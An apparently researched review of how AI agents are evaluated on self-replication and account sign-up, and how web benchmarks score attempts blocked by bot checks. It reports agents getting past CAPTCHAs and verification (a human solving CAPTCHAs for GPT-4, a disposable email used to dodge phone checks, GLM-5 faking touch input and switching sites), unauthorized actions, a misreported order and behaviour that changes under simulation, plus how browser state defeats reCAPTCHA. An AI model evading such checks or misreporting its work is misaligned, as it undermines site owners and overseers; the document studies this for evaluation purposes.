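In one run of the phishing task, an agent ended up on live sign-up pages anyway because it needed somewhere to host a fake login page. It ignored the mailbox the researchers had given it and tried to register with two web-hosting companies as "aiassistant@example.com". That domain is reserved for documentation, so no confirmation email could have reached the agent. It filled in the first company's form and gave up at a security check. On the second company's site, it got stuck repeatedly clicking the wrong element.

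The study's summary of that run mentions the loop but not the security check. Someone who read only the summary would blame the whole failure on the agent's navigation, although the security check had already forced the agent off one site.

### Milestones and expert help

Google's report on its first Gemini models, *Gemini* (2023), found that agents were not close to succeeding on most tasks of this kind. When every model fails, a count of completed tasks cannot distinguish a model that nearly succeeded from one that made no progress. Google DeepMind's tests of "self-proliferation", its name for replicating and acquiring resources, therefore add useful detail. The tests come from *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), and *Gemma 2* (Riviere, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) gives three models' results on ten of the challenges. The challenges include installing a Bitcoin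 wallet, which is the easiest, and setting up an open-source language model on a cloud server.

| Model | Challenges completed from start to finish | Challenges with every milestone passed | Milestones passed | Expert help needed to solve all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 16 of 45 | 13,026 bits |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 22 of 45 | 12,462 bits |
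| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 25 of 45 | 11,046 bits |

A milestone is one step of a challenge, and the researchers also tested milestones on their own. The last column shows how many bits of information an expert would have to give the model for it to finish. One bit answers an evenly balanced yes-or-no question, so choosing the best of eight equally likely next steps takes three bits. Even Gemini 1.5 Pro needed about 1,100 bits per challenge.

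Progress differed between the two finer measures. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed more than 1.5 times as many milestones as Gemini 1.0 Ultra but needed only 15% less help. Perhaps the steps it newly passed had needed little help to begin with.

Milestone scoring suits sign-up tests because it limits how much a single obstacle can lower the score. If registration is one of five milestones and the evaluator tests the other four separately, an agent blocked at sign-up loses a fifth of the score instead of all of it. The evaluator still has to report why the agent missed the milestone. *Gemma 2* does not state whether its agents started with accounts on the cloud services they used, so readers cannot tell whether platform checks contributed to the zeros in the table.

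Measuring help in bits works less well for account creation, because reasoning cannot supply some of what an agent lacks. For example, a service may text a six-digit code to the user's phone. There are a million possible codes, so an expert who reads one out provides about 20 bits, less than 2% of the help that Gemini 1.5 Pro needed on an average challenge. By this measure, the code would be a minor hint, but no agent could get past that step without a phone or help from an expert who had one.

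### Simulated services in RepliBench

RepliBench, AISI's 2025 benchmark, tests account creation but simulates the service where possible. AISI derived the benchmark's 20 evaluations from a version of fault tree analysis, an engineering method that works backward from an accident to the events required for it to happen. Here the accident is an AI system replicating across the internet. AISI split the capabilities this would require into smaller ones until each was small enough to test.

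In the AWS task, the agent signs up for an account and goes through simulated email and text-message verification. The test environment provides the messages, so the agent has to find each code and enter it in the right place. This is a fair test of following a procedure, but on the live site the agent would also need a phone number that the company would accept. AISI's description of the task mentions the two kinds of message but no risk scoring of the visitor.

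All seven models that AISI tested failed the identity check. They often tried to draw the fake identity card with a Python image library, which produced cards that were far too plain. Some used an image generator for the whole card, and others combined the two methods.

The models did better on most other tasks. The best one scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on 9 of the 20 when AISI counted only the hardest versions of the tasks. TakeOverBench, a website that tracks such benchmarks, lists a score of 68% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. AISI found that models were strong at navigating cloud providers' websites, choosing machines of a suitable size and handling cryptocurrency. The models had some success persuading simulated people to give them money.

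### Results since RepliBench

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published the most recent RepliBench results, from the third quarter of that year, without naming the models. The five best models were strongest at the early stages of replication (obtaining computing power and money) and weaker at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access to them.

The order of difficulty might be different on the real internet. In the early stages, an agent has to open accounts and pay for services at companies that try to keep automated customers out. Copying files onto a machine it already controls involves no such opponent, though keeping access to the machine might. A simulation that omits most of the companies' defenses therefore makes the early stages look easier than they are, and probably understates their difficulty more than that of copying. The published scores cannot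 show how large this effect is.

The institute's main result, the rise to above 60% on 11 of the 20 evaluations, may also leave out the identity check. The institute describes the 11 as covering obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, replicating and persisting, but doesn't mention obtaining money, the task where identity checks matter most. The published results therefore don't show whether newer image generators have changed the outcome of that task, as AISI expected they would. The tested models are also well over a year old, and current ones would probably score higher in the same simulations.

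Other recent replication tests have no sign-up step. *SOCK* (2025) uses five tasks with command-line tools in a controlled environment. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) puts an agent in a cluster of machines that resembles a company's, gives it access to files, manuals and logs, and assigns it an ordinary job such as keeping a service running. Its milestones track whether the agent decides to copy itself to get the job done, produces a working copy, and confirms that the copy solved the problem.

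Leaving out account creation is reasonable in that design because the threat is different. When a company runs an agent on its own cloud account, the agent can start new machines without registering anywhere, so checks on new customers would not stop it.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) still lists self-replication as one of seven risk areas, but it is less prominent in OpenAI's recent system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates models on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement, but does not rate replication or account creation separately.

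OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in realistic browsing and office environments, GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take actions such as circumventing controls or making unauthorized transactions. If that caution extends to bot checks, a newer model could score lower on a sign-up test than an older one because it stops at checks it could have passed.

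### What a failed component can rule out

AISI argues that, "under the model we are considering", an AI model that fails a component task probably cannot replicate. That qualification matters a lot for accounts, because there is usually more than one way to get what an account provides.

A fault tree has to distinguish causes that are all required from causes that are each sufficient. An agent trying to run a copy of itself can get computing power from sources other than AWS. If it fails to register there, it might try a smaller company that accepts cryptocurrency, use a stolen login or pay a person to register. To conclude that the agent cannot get computing power, an evaluator has to show that it would fail at every realistic alternative, or at least explain why the alternatives are equally hard.

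The GPT-4 episode already pointed to this problem, since the model got a person to solve two CAPTCHAs that it could not see. Anthropic has since reported a clearer case, from a security test with accidental internet access. Claude Mythos 5 could not pay for the phone number it needed to register an email address, then found a free disposable email service and used it to open an account on a software repository. A test of phone verification would have correctly recorded a failure at that step, but the result would have wrongly implied that the model could not open the repository account.

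The argument also requires the test to be no harder than the real task. METR chose its 12 tasks on this principle. Kinniment and colleagues were fairly confident that an agent able to replicate in messy real conditions could do most or all of them, so an agent that failed most of them was probably far from replicating. AISI's identity check also meets this requirement in one respect, because a forged card that cannot fool a simple program is unlikely to fool a bank.

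However, a simulated check can be easier than the real one in some ways and harder in others. The simple program may be less strict than a bank, but an applicant at a real bank could present a stolen document or ask a friend to apply. If the simulation allows only forgery, an agent can fail even though it would have found another way through at a real bank. The safest conclusion from a failure is therefore that the method the test allowed did not work.

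Even a failure at a necessary step applies only to the agent as the researchers built it. In the METR pilot, the release version of GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than an earlier version. OpenAI had trained it further to be more helpful and less harmful, and the improvement on replication tasks was a side effect. METR warned that further training, or better software around a model, could produce a more capable agent. An agent might improve at sign-up tests with just a new browsing tool or a mailbox it can read.

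A failed component is therefore strong evidence when the step has no substitute, the simulated version is plainly easier than the real one, and the agent tried and failed, according to the logs. There may well be no substitute for installing and running a copy of the model's weights, but there are substitutes for registering with one named company.

### What passing every component can show

AISI accepts that a model could pass every component and still be unable to replicate. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) adds that such a model would not necessarily try to replicate unless told to.

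In Google DeepMind's evaluation, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed every milestone in two of the ten challenges when it attempted the milestones one at a time, but it completed neither challenge from start to finish. Small error rates compound over a long task. An agent that gets each of eight steps right 90% of the time will get through all eight only 43% of the time, if its errors are independent. An agent also has to carry the results of one step into the next, which the METR agents that didn't pass on their logins failed to do. A test that supplies a fresh login at the start of each component would not detect this failure.

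Allowing multiple attempts widens the gap. AISI's 50% scores use pass@10, which counts a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on 6.7% of single attempts will have a pass@10 of 50%, because 1 − 0.933¹⁰ is about 0.50. An agent that had to complete two such tasks in a row, with one attempt at each, would succeed about once in 220 tries.

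Allowing ten attempts is reasonable for a task like writing a script, because an AI system on its own machine can keep trying until the script works, but it is harder to justify for a sign-up. A simulated service can be reset after each attempt, while a real one may recognize the device and scrutinize each new attempt more closely. Google imposes a 30-day wait after two failed selfie attempts, so ten attempts at that check would take months. A sign-up evaluation should therefore also report the success rate on the first attempt.

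Simulation can also change whether a model attempts a task. Some models refused RepliBench tasks once they noticed the simulation. In contrast, newer models that Anthropic tested in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, and Anthropic was cautious about applying the results to the real world. A model that readily registers with an imitation of AWS may not be equally willing to register on the real site.

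Evaluators have good reasons to accept these limits. A live test creates real accounts, and agents with internet access can do much worse. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that in 10 of 122 runs of one security challenge in July 2026, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. AISI wants end-to-end tests in realistic security environments but expects them to be difficult to build.

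Evaluators could make simulated sign-ups more informative by varying the defenses, as RepliBench already does when it tests the theft of model weights against security measures of different strengths. One version could accept any visitor, another could require a phone number that the agent must obtain, and a third could close suspicious accounts after a week. The results would show which defenses stop which agents, although the evaluator would still have to find out which version resembles a given company's site.

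Evaluators can also test both the sign-up and the steps after it. They can let the agent try to register, record how far it gets and what stopped it, and then give it a working account. A blocked agent would still get a score for renting the machine and installing the software. The evaluators would have to report that they supplied the account, so that nobody thinks the agent opened it itself.

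## Benchmarks on live websites and how they score a blocked attempt

Most benchmarks for web agents set everyday tasks, such as finding a recipe, comparing flights or filling a shopping cart. Many run on real websites, where an agent can encounter platform checks even if its task needs no account. Benchmark designers have therefore had to decide how to score blocked attempts, and their rules differ. The choice of rule matters more in a sign-up test, where blocks are likely to be more common.

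### Why ordinary web tasks meet platform checks

Websites block automated visitors to stop scraping, fraud and overload, and a benchmark run looks to them much like any other automated visit. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) measured how online businesses treat such visitors. On 30 September 2026, its researchers sent about five requests to each of 555 websites from two programs, a simple page-fetcher and a browser running without a visible window, both of which openly identified themselves as agents. At least one of the programs was challenged or refused at 119 sites (21%). The researchers could identify a commercial bot-management service at 91 of the 119, and a single service accounted for 61, so a policy change at that one company could shift benchmark results on many sites at once.

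*Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) tested four browser configurations on 10,000 websites. Between 7% and 15% of visits ended in a "soft block", depending on the configuration, and bot detection caused 82% of these. Blocking depended on which company delivered a site's pages, not on how popular the site was. Mixing popular and obscure sites in a benchmark will therefore not balance out the blocks.

Designers often check that a site opens before they include it, but loading the home page is weak evidence that an agent can reach the registration form. *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026) reports that websites denied an automated Chromium browser access to 0.2% of landing pages and 10.4% of the next five pages. A registration form is usually one of those later pages.

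The same study found that block rates for simple crawlers do not apply to AI agents. On later pages delivered by Cloudflare, sites denied the Chromium crawler 21.6% of the time but the two agents only 0.5% to 1.0% of the time. The researchers concluded that how software controls the browser matters more than whether an AI chooses the links.

Some benchmarks avoid anti-bot defenses by simulating websites. *REAL*, by Garg, Caples and colleagues, uses copies of 11 popular sites without CAPTCHAs and logs the agent in beforehand. Benchmarks that use live websites need a rule for scoring blocked attempts.

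### The WebVoyager audit

Many published evaluations do not report which rule they used to score blocked attempts. WebVoyager, one of the most widely used live benchmarks, has 643 tasks on 15 websites, including Amazon, GitHub and Google Flights. *Emergence WebVoyager*, published in March 2026, compares 11 published results and uses two annotators to review every task independently.

For three of the 11 results, one for an agent called Wilbur and two for versions of Agent-E, a CAPTCHA or a rate limit (a cap on how many requests a visitor may make) counted as a failure. The audit lists the rule for the other eight as unknown. Those eight include the six highest success rates, from 82% to 90.5%, all from evaluations that had removed some tasks. The three evaluations that counted blocks as failures used all 643 tasks and reported success rates between 53% and 81.2%. The high-scoring agents are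 mostly newer and may be better, but the published figures are not enough to tell how much of their lead, if any, comes from more lenient scoring.

Removing tasks also involves judgment. Browser Use, an open-source agent, left out 55 tasks as impossible, though the audit found many were only difficult. The company Skyvern made some tasks easier, for instance by accepting a cookie recipe rated 4.5 stars where the original task required five.

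The revised benchmark has 535 tasks and explicit rules for blocked attempts. A person may step in only when a CAPTCHA appears on a website that the task requires. The agent may retry only if the failure clearly had an external cause, such as a CAPTCHA, a rate limit or a temporary outage. It may not retry after a reasoning or navigation error or a bug in its own software.

Under these rules, OpenAI's browsing agent Operator completed 68.6% of the tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported on the original benchmark. Its success rate ranged from 35% on Booking.com to 100% on Apple's website.

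The researchers changed several other things at the same time, so the 18-point gap cannot be attributed to CAPTCHAs. They replaced about 15% of the original tasks, which a model could answer from memory, with harder ones. They failed any agent that found the answer on a website other than the one named in the task. They also rewrote vague instructions, updated old dates and had two people judge every run. If the new CAPTCHA rule had any effect, it probably helped Operator, since a person could clear a check that would otherwise have ended the attempt.

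The success rate for each website also does not show why agents do better on some sites than on others. Booking.com may have stricter checks than Apple, but it also has calendars, filters and prices that change by the hour, so the difference could come from the checks or from these features.

### Four ways to score a blocked attempt

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks on live websites. Platform checks block 20 attempts, and the agent solves 60 of the other 80. The table shows how these invented results score under four rules.

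| Rule | Calculation | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Count a block as a failure | 60 of 100 | 60% |
| Exclude blocked attempts | 60 of 80 | 75% |
| Let a human clear the check; the agent then solves half of the 20 blocked tasks | 60 + 10 of 100 | 70% |
| Count passing the check as misconduct | Share of checks the agent tries to pass | A separate safety score |

The agent behaves identically under the first two rules, but its score differs by 15 points. The exclusion rule gives the highest score because excluding the blocked tasks is equivalent to assuming that the agent would have solved 75% of them too. In this example, it can solve only half of them once a person has gotten it past the block.

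In a sign-up test, scores could differ far more depending on how blocks are counted. If checks block 80 of 100 registrations and the agent completes 15 of the other 20, it scores 15% when blocks count as failures and 75% when the evaluator excludes them. If a person clears the checks and the agent then completes half of the 80 blocked registrations, it scores 55%.

#### Excluding blocked attempts or whole websites

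Designers can exclude websites before they write any tasks. For *CAP*, a benchmark whose tasks typically span several websites, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with 139 popular sites and dropped the 31 that block automation or require a login, so that they would not mistake barriers to access for a lack of capability. The best of the eight agents they tested still met every requirement in only 8.0% of tasks, and human participants did so in 10.0%. A very low score on live websites therefore does not necessarily mean that the agent was blocked.

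The same filter would remove most of the relevant websites from a sign-up test, because agents need accounts on the sites that require a login.

Designers can also exclude tasks after seeing which sites block their agents. *Back to Basics* (Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) did this with WebVoyager. One of its agents scored 60.3% on all 643 tasks and 69.2% on the 536 that remained after the exclusions. Of the 107 removed tasks, 43 were on Cambridge Dictionary, where 93% of attempts ended with the agent reporting a bot check, compared with at most 2.4% on each of the other 14 sites. The other 64 were removed because earlier researchers had judged them impossible (48) or because their wording was outdated (16).

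Removing only the dictionary tasks would have raised the agent's score to roughly 64%, so the block accounts for a little under half of the nine-point gain. An agent that solves none of WebVoyager's dictionary tasks and 85% of the other 600 scores 79% if blocks count as failures, six points less than if the dictionary tasks were excluded. The six highest published WebVoyager results lie within 8.5 points of one another, so this difference could easily change their order.

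On Online-Mind2Web, another live benchmark, Pham-Dinh and colleagues removed nine websites where at least half of the attempts ended at a check, and the same agent's score rose only from 25.7% to 26.1%. Those sites held only 20 of the 300 tasks, and the percentages imply that the agent had solved about four of them. Some of the sites blocked it only part of the time, so excluding them removed successes as well as blocked attempts.

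The rule for choosing sites ignored CAPTCHAs at login or sign-up because a task may not need an account. This is sensible for a test of browsing, but a site can let agents read every page and still stop them from opening an account, so the low block rates on the remaining sites are weak evidence of how often sites block registration.

#### Letting a human clear the check

*Emergence WebVoyager* permits human help, so evaluators don't have to guess how the agent would have done on the blocked tasks. A person can solve a puzzle on the screen, but has nothing to solve if the site blocks the page from loading or silently rejects the form. In those cases the evaluator can only try again.

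Retries can change a score as much as human help can. If a site randomly blocks 40% of attempts, an agent with one attempt succeeds 60% of the time. With two retries, it succeeds about 94% of the time, because all three attempts fail only 6.4% of the time. Retries would help less on sign-up pages that recognize a returning device.

#### Counting a passed check as misconduct

A safety benchmark can treat a check as a boundary that the agent should respect, whereas the other three rules treat it as an obstacle to the task. *RiOSWorld* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 492 risky tasks on a simulated computer. In 33 of these, a page with Google's reCAPTCHA appeared while the agent was doing an ordinary job. The benchmark defines the risk in these tasks as trying to get past the check without the user's authorization.

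For each run, a language model reads the agent's responses and judges whether the agent intended to click and complete the reCAPTCHA, and a separate program checks whether the risky outcome occurred. A run counts as unsafe if any step is unsafe. On average, the models intended to complete the reCAPTCHA in 74.6% of runs and completed the risky action in 37.5%. The intent rate ranged from 45.5% for GPT-4.1 to 96.3% for one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

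These figures probably overstate how readily the models would ignore a user's wishes. The judge's instructions do not mention authorization, so an agent whose user had approved the step would get the same verdict. The agents also had instructions to try their best and not to declare a task impossible too easily. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current agents may behave quite differently.

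RiOSWorld also has 33 tasks labeled "account fraud", in which the agent sees a forged login page, such as a copy of GitHub's or Yahoo's, and risks giving away a password. The judge counts any attempt to click or type on the page as unsafe. Average rates were 84.9% for intention and 20.5% for completion. Despite the label, these rates measure how easily a fake page fools an agent, not whether the agent could open an account.

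Treating a passed check as misconduct can reverse a ranking. Suppose a second agent in the 100-task example also solves 60 of the 80 open tasks, but gets past 10 of the 20 checks by itself and solves 5 of the tasks behind them. It scores 65% when blocked attempts count as failures, ahead of the first agent's 60%. But if each passed check counts as a violation, it has 10 and the first agent has none. Anyone measuring what a fraudster could do with an agent would want the 65%, while a company choosing an assistant for its staff may care more about the 10 violations.

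An evaluator can also record a block as a separate result. *RADAR* (2026), which tests how well AI agents can use government websites, labels a site "blocked" if it actively rejected automated access and "inaccessible" if the server, network or testing tool failed. The study set out to measure governments' readiness for AI agents, and a "blocked" label is evidence of that readiness. In a sign-up test, the same distinction would keep evaluators from counting a server outage as a successful defense.

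### A live benchmark with some registration

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to a sign-up test among the live benchmarks of 2026. Its 153 tasks on 144 websites include purchases, bookings and job applications, and some involve registration along the way. For example, one agent signed up for an account on the scheduling site Doodle before submitting a meeting poll. The test software intercepts the final request, so the agent does not place an order or send an application.

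The benchmark combines two of the scoring rules. It excludes tasks that require a phone code or government identity check and counts most other blocks as failures. An agent can still pass if it completes every required step and is then blocked at a point that the task's rules allow. Despite these exclusions, demands for a one-time code, email confirmation or stored billing details stopped agents at the last step on sites such as Crunchyroll and Asana.

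The best of eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3% of the tasks. The researchers read the records of 26 of its failed runs. A bot check stopped the agent in eight of them, the agent got stuck at login or sign-up in five, and it stopped just before the final submission in seven. Some runs failed for more than one reason.

If the sample were typical, bot checks would have affected about 31 of the model's 102 failures, or a fifth of all tasks in the benchmark. Excluding those tasks would raise the model's score from 33% to about 42%. But with a sample of only 26 runs, the true share could be anywhere from roughly 14% to 52% of failures, even if the researchers chose the runs at random. The breakdown also covers only one model and does not separate signing up from logging in, so it does not show how often registrations were blocked.

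A person completed every task in the same recording environment, which gives the benchmark a useful control. It suggests that the tasks were possible and that the blocks had to do with the agents' automated browsers, behavior or network connections. A sign-up test could use the same control with little extra work. If a person with the same machine, address and phone number cannot register either, the agent's failure is almost no evidence about its ability.

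### Websites that change between tests

Scores on live websites also change because the websites do. *WebCanvas* (2024) tracked its live benchmark for three months, during which 7 tasks expired and the recorded solutions to another 11 changed. The losses are much larger over longer periods. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, an older benchmark based on saved web pages, and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference solutions.

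Xue and colleagues then built Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and left out sites with strong bot protection. Operator solved 61% of the tasks, which is lower than either of its WebVoyager results. Because the benchmark excludes those sites, Operator's failures on it are more likely to reflect the difficulty of the tasks.

Such a filter goes out of date. By October 2026, Pham-Dinh and colleagues had found nine Online-Mind2Web sites that blocked at least half of their agents' attempts. WebVoyager's designers also tried to avoid sites with CAPTCHAs, but one of the sites they chose, Cambridge Dictionary, now blocks nearly every attempt from Pham-Dinh and colleagues' network. Part of the difference from the designers' original checks may come from the network or browser, because a site that blocks one laboratory may admit another. A designer's statement that a benchmark contains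 no protected sites therefore holds only for the date and equipment of the original check.

Xue and colleagues promise to replace tasks that become outdated or infeasible with new ones of similar difficulty. This keeps the benchmark usable, but if the replaced tasks are often on sites that have started to block agents, the benchmark's sites will become more permissive over time. Scores could then stay level while the web as a whole became harder for agents to use. A sign-up benchmark maintained this way would gradually come to test the services with the weakest defenses.

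Xu and colleagues accept that scores on their benchmark will drift and try to limit the effect. They wrote and tested each task within about a week, avoided questions whose answers change quickly, and advise others to publish the test date with the score. These measures help more with changing content than with platform checks, which can change within that week.

### Reading the logs

*WebFovea* (2026) grouped 100 live tasks by the best result that any version of its agent achieved. The agent answered about 55 correctly, and its own errors accounted for only about 7 of the rest. In 13 tasks, the reference answer was outdated or used a different definition. Another 16 were on websites that the researchers could not reach from their network, and 6 had structural obstacles such as image CAPTCHAs. The groups are approximate and overlap slightly, but a reader who saw only a score of 55% would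 greatly overestimate how often the agent made a mistake.

Finding the causes requires a record of each run. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should systematically examine an agent's inputs, actions and outputs. They collected cases in which pass-or-fail scores had overstated or understated what agents could do. Some agents had found the answers online, while others were marked as failing because of missing tools, faulty grading or refusals. In their own test case, a simulated airline help desk, errors and ambiguities in the tasks had led the benchmark to understate by nearly 50% how often agents succeeded on all five attempts at a task.

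Kirgis and colleagues list CAPTCHAs under external validity, because the checks limit how useful a capable web agent will be in practice. Obstacles in the test environment usually count as threats to internal validity, meaning that the score misrepresents the agent's capability. They add that the boundary between the two depends on what the evaluation claims to measure, as it does for platform checks in a sign-up test.

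In one ClawBench run, the model GLM-5 had to apply for a rental apartment on Zillow, which asked it to press and hold a button to prove that it was human. The agent tried holding the button, recognized that the page was there to stop automation, and then sent artificial touch signals. When that failed too, it switched to another rental website, although the task named Zillow, and eventually stopped. The recorded result is only a failure, but an evaluator with the log could exclude the run, repeat it with a person holding the button, or count the artificial touches as misconduct.

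Other failures in the same benchmark were not caused by blocks. GPT-5.4 scored 6.5% and made only four browser tool calls in its median run, so many of its attempts ended before a website could have done much to stop it.

Logs can also be misleading. In *Beyond the Landing Page*, 17% to 24% of the pages agents visited contained traces of a challenge, although sites rarely denied the agents access. An evaluator who searched the saved pages for the name of a CAPTCHA product would count far too many blocks. Agents' reports are also unreliable. In another ClawBench run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated that both items in a DoorDash order were correct, but it had added the wrong item and the checkout request lacked a required field. Evaluators of sign-up tasks should therefore confirm success by logging in to the new account, and confirm a block by checking both the screen and the server's response.

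A few cases confirmed in the logs are enough to show that an agent sometimes tries to defeat a CAPTCHA. But to estimate a block rate, evaluators have to read the logs and classify every failed run, or a random sample of them, and say how many they could not explain.

*Detecting Bot Detection* found that 83% of the web-measurement papers it surveyed did not report blocking at all. It recommends publishing the block rate, the browser and its version, whether the browser ran with a visible window, any measures to disguise automation, and which companies delivered the sites' pages. Evaluators of sign-ups could add the raw counts, such as "60 solved, 20 failed, 20 blocked". Readers could then work out the score with blocks counted as failures (60%) or excluded (75%). If they see only "75%", they can't tell that any website blocked the agent.

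## Experiments that change the platform check or the browser

A log can show that a platform check stopped a run, but not what the agent would have done if it had passed. To find that out, researchers have to run the same agent again with a different check or a different browser. The studies that come closest to this use login forms, survey forms and stand-alone puzzles on pages that the researchers control, so they can see the check's result.

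### The same agent in different browsers

*Broken Gates* used seven purpose-built web pages, each with a simple login form and a different configuration of a commercial platform check. The checks were the real products, and the vendors' own servers returned the verdicts. The pages had been online for more than eight months before the final tests, with regular harmless visits to provide data for the checks that learn from a site's traffic.

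In the main experiment, the researchers ran four open-source agents against three of the checks. They kept each agent's software and task the same and changed only the browser and its saved state from earlier use. They tested four such conditions, running 20 trials for each combination of agent, check and condition.

Google's reCAPTCHA v3, which silently scores each visit, gave the clearest result. In three conditions it blocked all four agents in all 20 trials. In the fourth, each agent logged in at least 18 times out of 20, and the few failures came from agents that did not finish the form. The score was 0.1 in the three blocked conditions and between 0.7 and 1.0 in the successful runs, so any threshold between 0.1 and 0.7 would have produced the same results as Google's default of 0.5.

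An evaluator who had used only one of the first three conditions would have reported a success rate of 0%, while one who had used only the fourth would have reported 90% or more for the same agent on the same page. The conditions differed in several respects at once, so the experiment shows the combined effect of the browser and its state, not how much each item of state contributed.

The other two checks responded differently. The table shows how many of the four agents each check admitted.

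| Check | Agent's default browser | Two intermediate conditions | Fourth condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA v3 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| reCAPTCHA v2, invisible version | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Cloudflare Turnstile, invisible version | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Turnstile admitted one agent in every browser and another in none. It admitted the remaining two as soon as they left their default browser. The researchers attribute this to the way each agent's software operates the browser, which stayed the same across the conditions. The invisible version of reCAPTCHA v2 never admitted two of the agents. (At one point the paper describes both versions of reCAPTCHA as admitting every agent in the fourth condition, but its results table contradicts this for version 2.)

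Evaluators therefore can't remove the problem by agreeing on one standard browser. The same browser may help one agent pass a first check but not a second, and help another agent pass the second but not the first. Testing each agent in at least two browsers would still show how much its score depends on the browser.

In each of the 48 combinations of agent, check and condition, either none of the 20 trials ended in admission or at least 18 did. Because the results were so consistent, the last 15 trials of a combination added little to the first five. An evaluator limited to 20 attempts would probably learn more from five attempts in each of four browsers than from 20 in one.

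### How far the login result carries over

*Broken Gates* also crawled 350,174 landing pages and found at least one of four bot-detection services on 35,786 of them, about 10%. reCAPTCHA v3, which had the most dramatic result, accounted for 67% of the detected deployments.

The crawl did not visit registration forms, where sites often put their checks, so the 67% is not a share of sign-up pages. The crawl also could not detect defenses that platforms had built themselves, and it counted any page that loaded the service's script, whether or not the site acted on the score.

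The experiment also tested login rather than registration. The agents received a working username and password and had two fields to fill in. When someone registers, a site may also require a phone code, count the accounts opened from one device or close the account a week later. It can also use a stricter threshold for new accounts than for returning customers. If the page had required a phone code, the fourth condition could also have ended in 0 of 20. The experiment shows how much browser state can change an admission rate, but it does not estimate the rate for any real sign-up page.

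Many real websites are more lenient than these test pages. *Nearly two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot test* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the bot-protection company DataDome sent ten kinds of simulated bot to popular websites, and 65.3% of the sites detected none of them. Only 2.4% stopped or challenged all ten. Changing the browser would make no difference on a site that detects no bots. However, DataDome has an interest in finding that websites need more protection, and a large email provider has more reason than most sites to be strict.

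The result could also become outdated quickly. DataDome's data show that AI bot traffic to login pages rose more than eightfold in the first half of 2026, so website owners have a reason to change how they treat agents there. The experiment covered only desktop Chrome. *Broken Gates* also warns that reCAPTCHA v3 scores can drift over time and differ between sites.

### The same browser with different models

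The researchers then kept the browser condition that had passed reCAPTCHA v3 and changed the language model instead. They tested four models in each of two agent programs, Skyvern and Browser-Use, with 100 attempts per pairing. The agents completed between 55% and 99% of the logins. Every completed login scored 0.9 or higher, and every failure occurred because the agent never submitted the form.

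With admission held at practically 100%, these percentages are about as close to a pure measure of task skill as a live test can get. Even so, they do not belong to the models alone:

| Model | Completed in Skyvern | Completed in Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 99% | 98% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 97% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 55% | 98% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93% | 73% |

DeepSeek's model looks far more skilled than OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in Skyvern, but less skilled in Browser-Use. An evaluator who removed every effect of the platform would still have to decide whether to rank models, programs or combinations of the two.

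GPT-4o-mini, a small and inexpensive model from 2024, did as well as any other model. A two-field login form evidently does not need a powerful model, though models might differ more on a long registration form. In the agents' default browsers, reCAPTCHA v3 would probably have blocked all eight pairings and hidden the differences in the table, so an agent that completes 55% of its logins would have scored the same as one that completes 99%.

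### How to read 0 of 20

Suppose an agent scores 0 out of 20. If its true success rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of this score is (1 − *p*)²⁰. For an agent that succeeds 10% of the time, that is about 12%, so the score would not be surprising.

The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

Twenty failures and no successes are therefore compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. A common shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of trials, gives 15%. Getting the bound below 1% takes 299 failures and no successes, which is a lot of attempts on a live service that detects repeated visits. Eighteen successes out of 20 are compatible with a true rate as low as about 72%.

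The 14% bound applies to end-to-end success, not task skill, because a flawless agent that the platform admits 1% of the time will also usually score 0 out of 20. The fourth condition in *Broken Gates* separates the two for its four agents, which completed nearly every login once reCAPTCHA v3 admitted them. Most sign-up tests don't include a comparison like this.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If a fixed property of the browser decides all 20 outcomes, as the all-or-nothing results suggest, the bound applies only to that browser on that page. For browsers in general, the evaluator has only one observation, a failure, which gives an upper bound of 95% on the agent's success rate.

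### The agent that declined

The same study tested unmodified commercial products. Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, refused to fill in or submit the login forms in every trial, citing concerns about bypassing authentication. Manus, a cloud agent, tried but scored 0 out of 20 on every check. A table of success rates would show zeros for both, without distinguishing refusal from failure.

Comet never worked on the form or submitted anything a check could refuse, so its zeros are not evidence of inability or of a block. Task skill and admission are both rates per attempt, so neither can be calculated without attempts. The trials do measure how often the agent tries at all, and Comet's rate was zero with this prompt.

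The prompt gave the agent a username and password and told it to try to solve any verification challenge it met. Comet might have behaved differently without the second instruction, or if the user had explained that the account was their own. A refusal can also disappear in the next version of a product, so anyone relying on it as a safeguard should retest it.

Manus's zeros probably have more than one cause. On pages with puzzles, it often found and started the puzzle but could not finish it, which is evidence of weak task skill. Pages with only a silent check had no puzzle to fail, so the more likely explanation there is that the check refused it.

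### Detection tests by companies that sell detection

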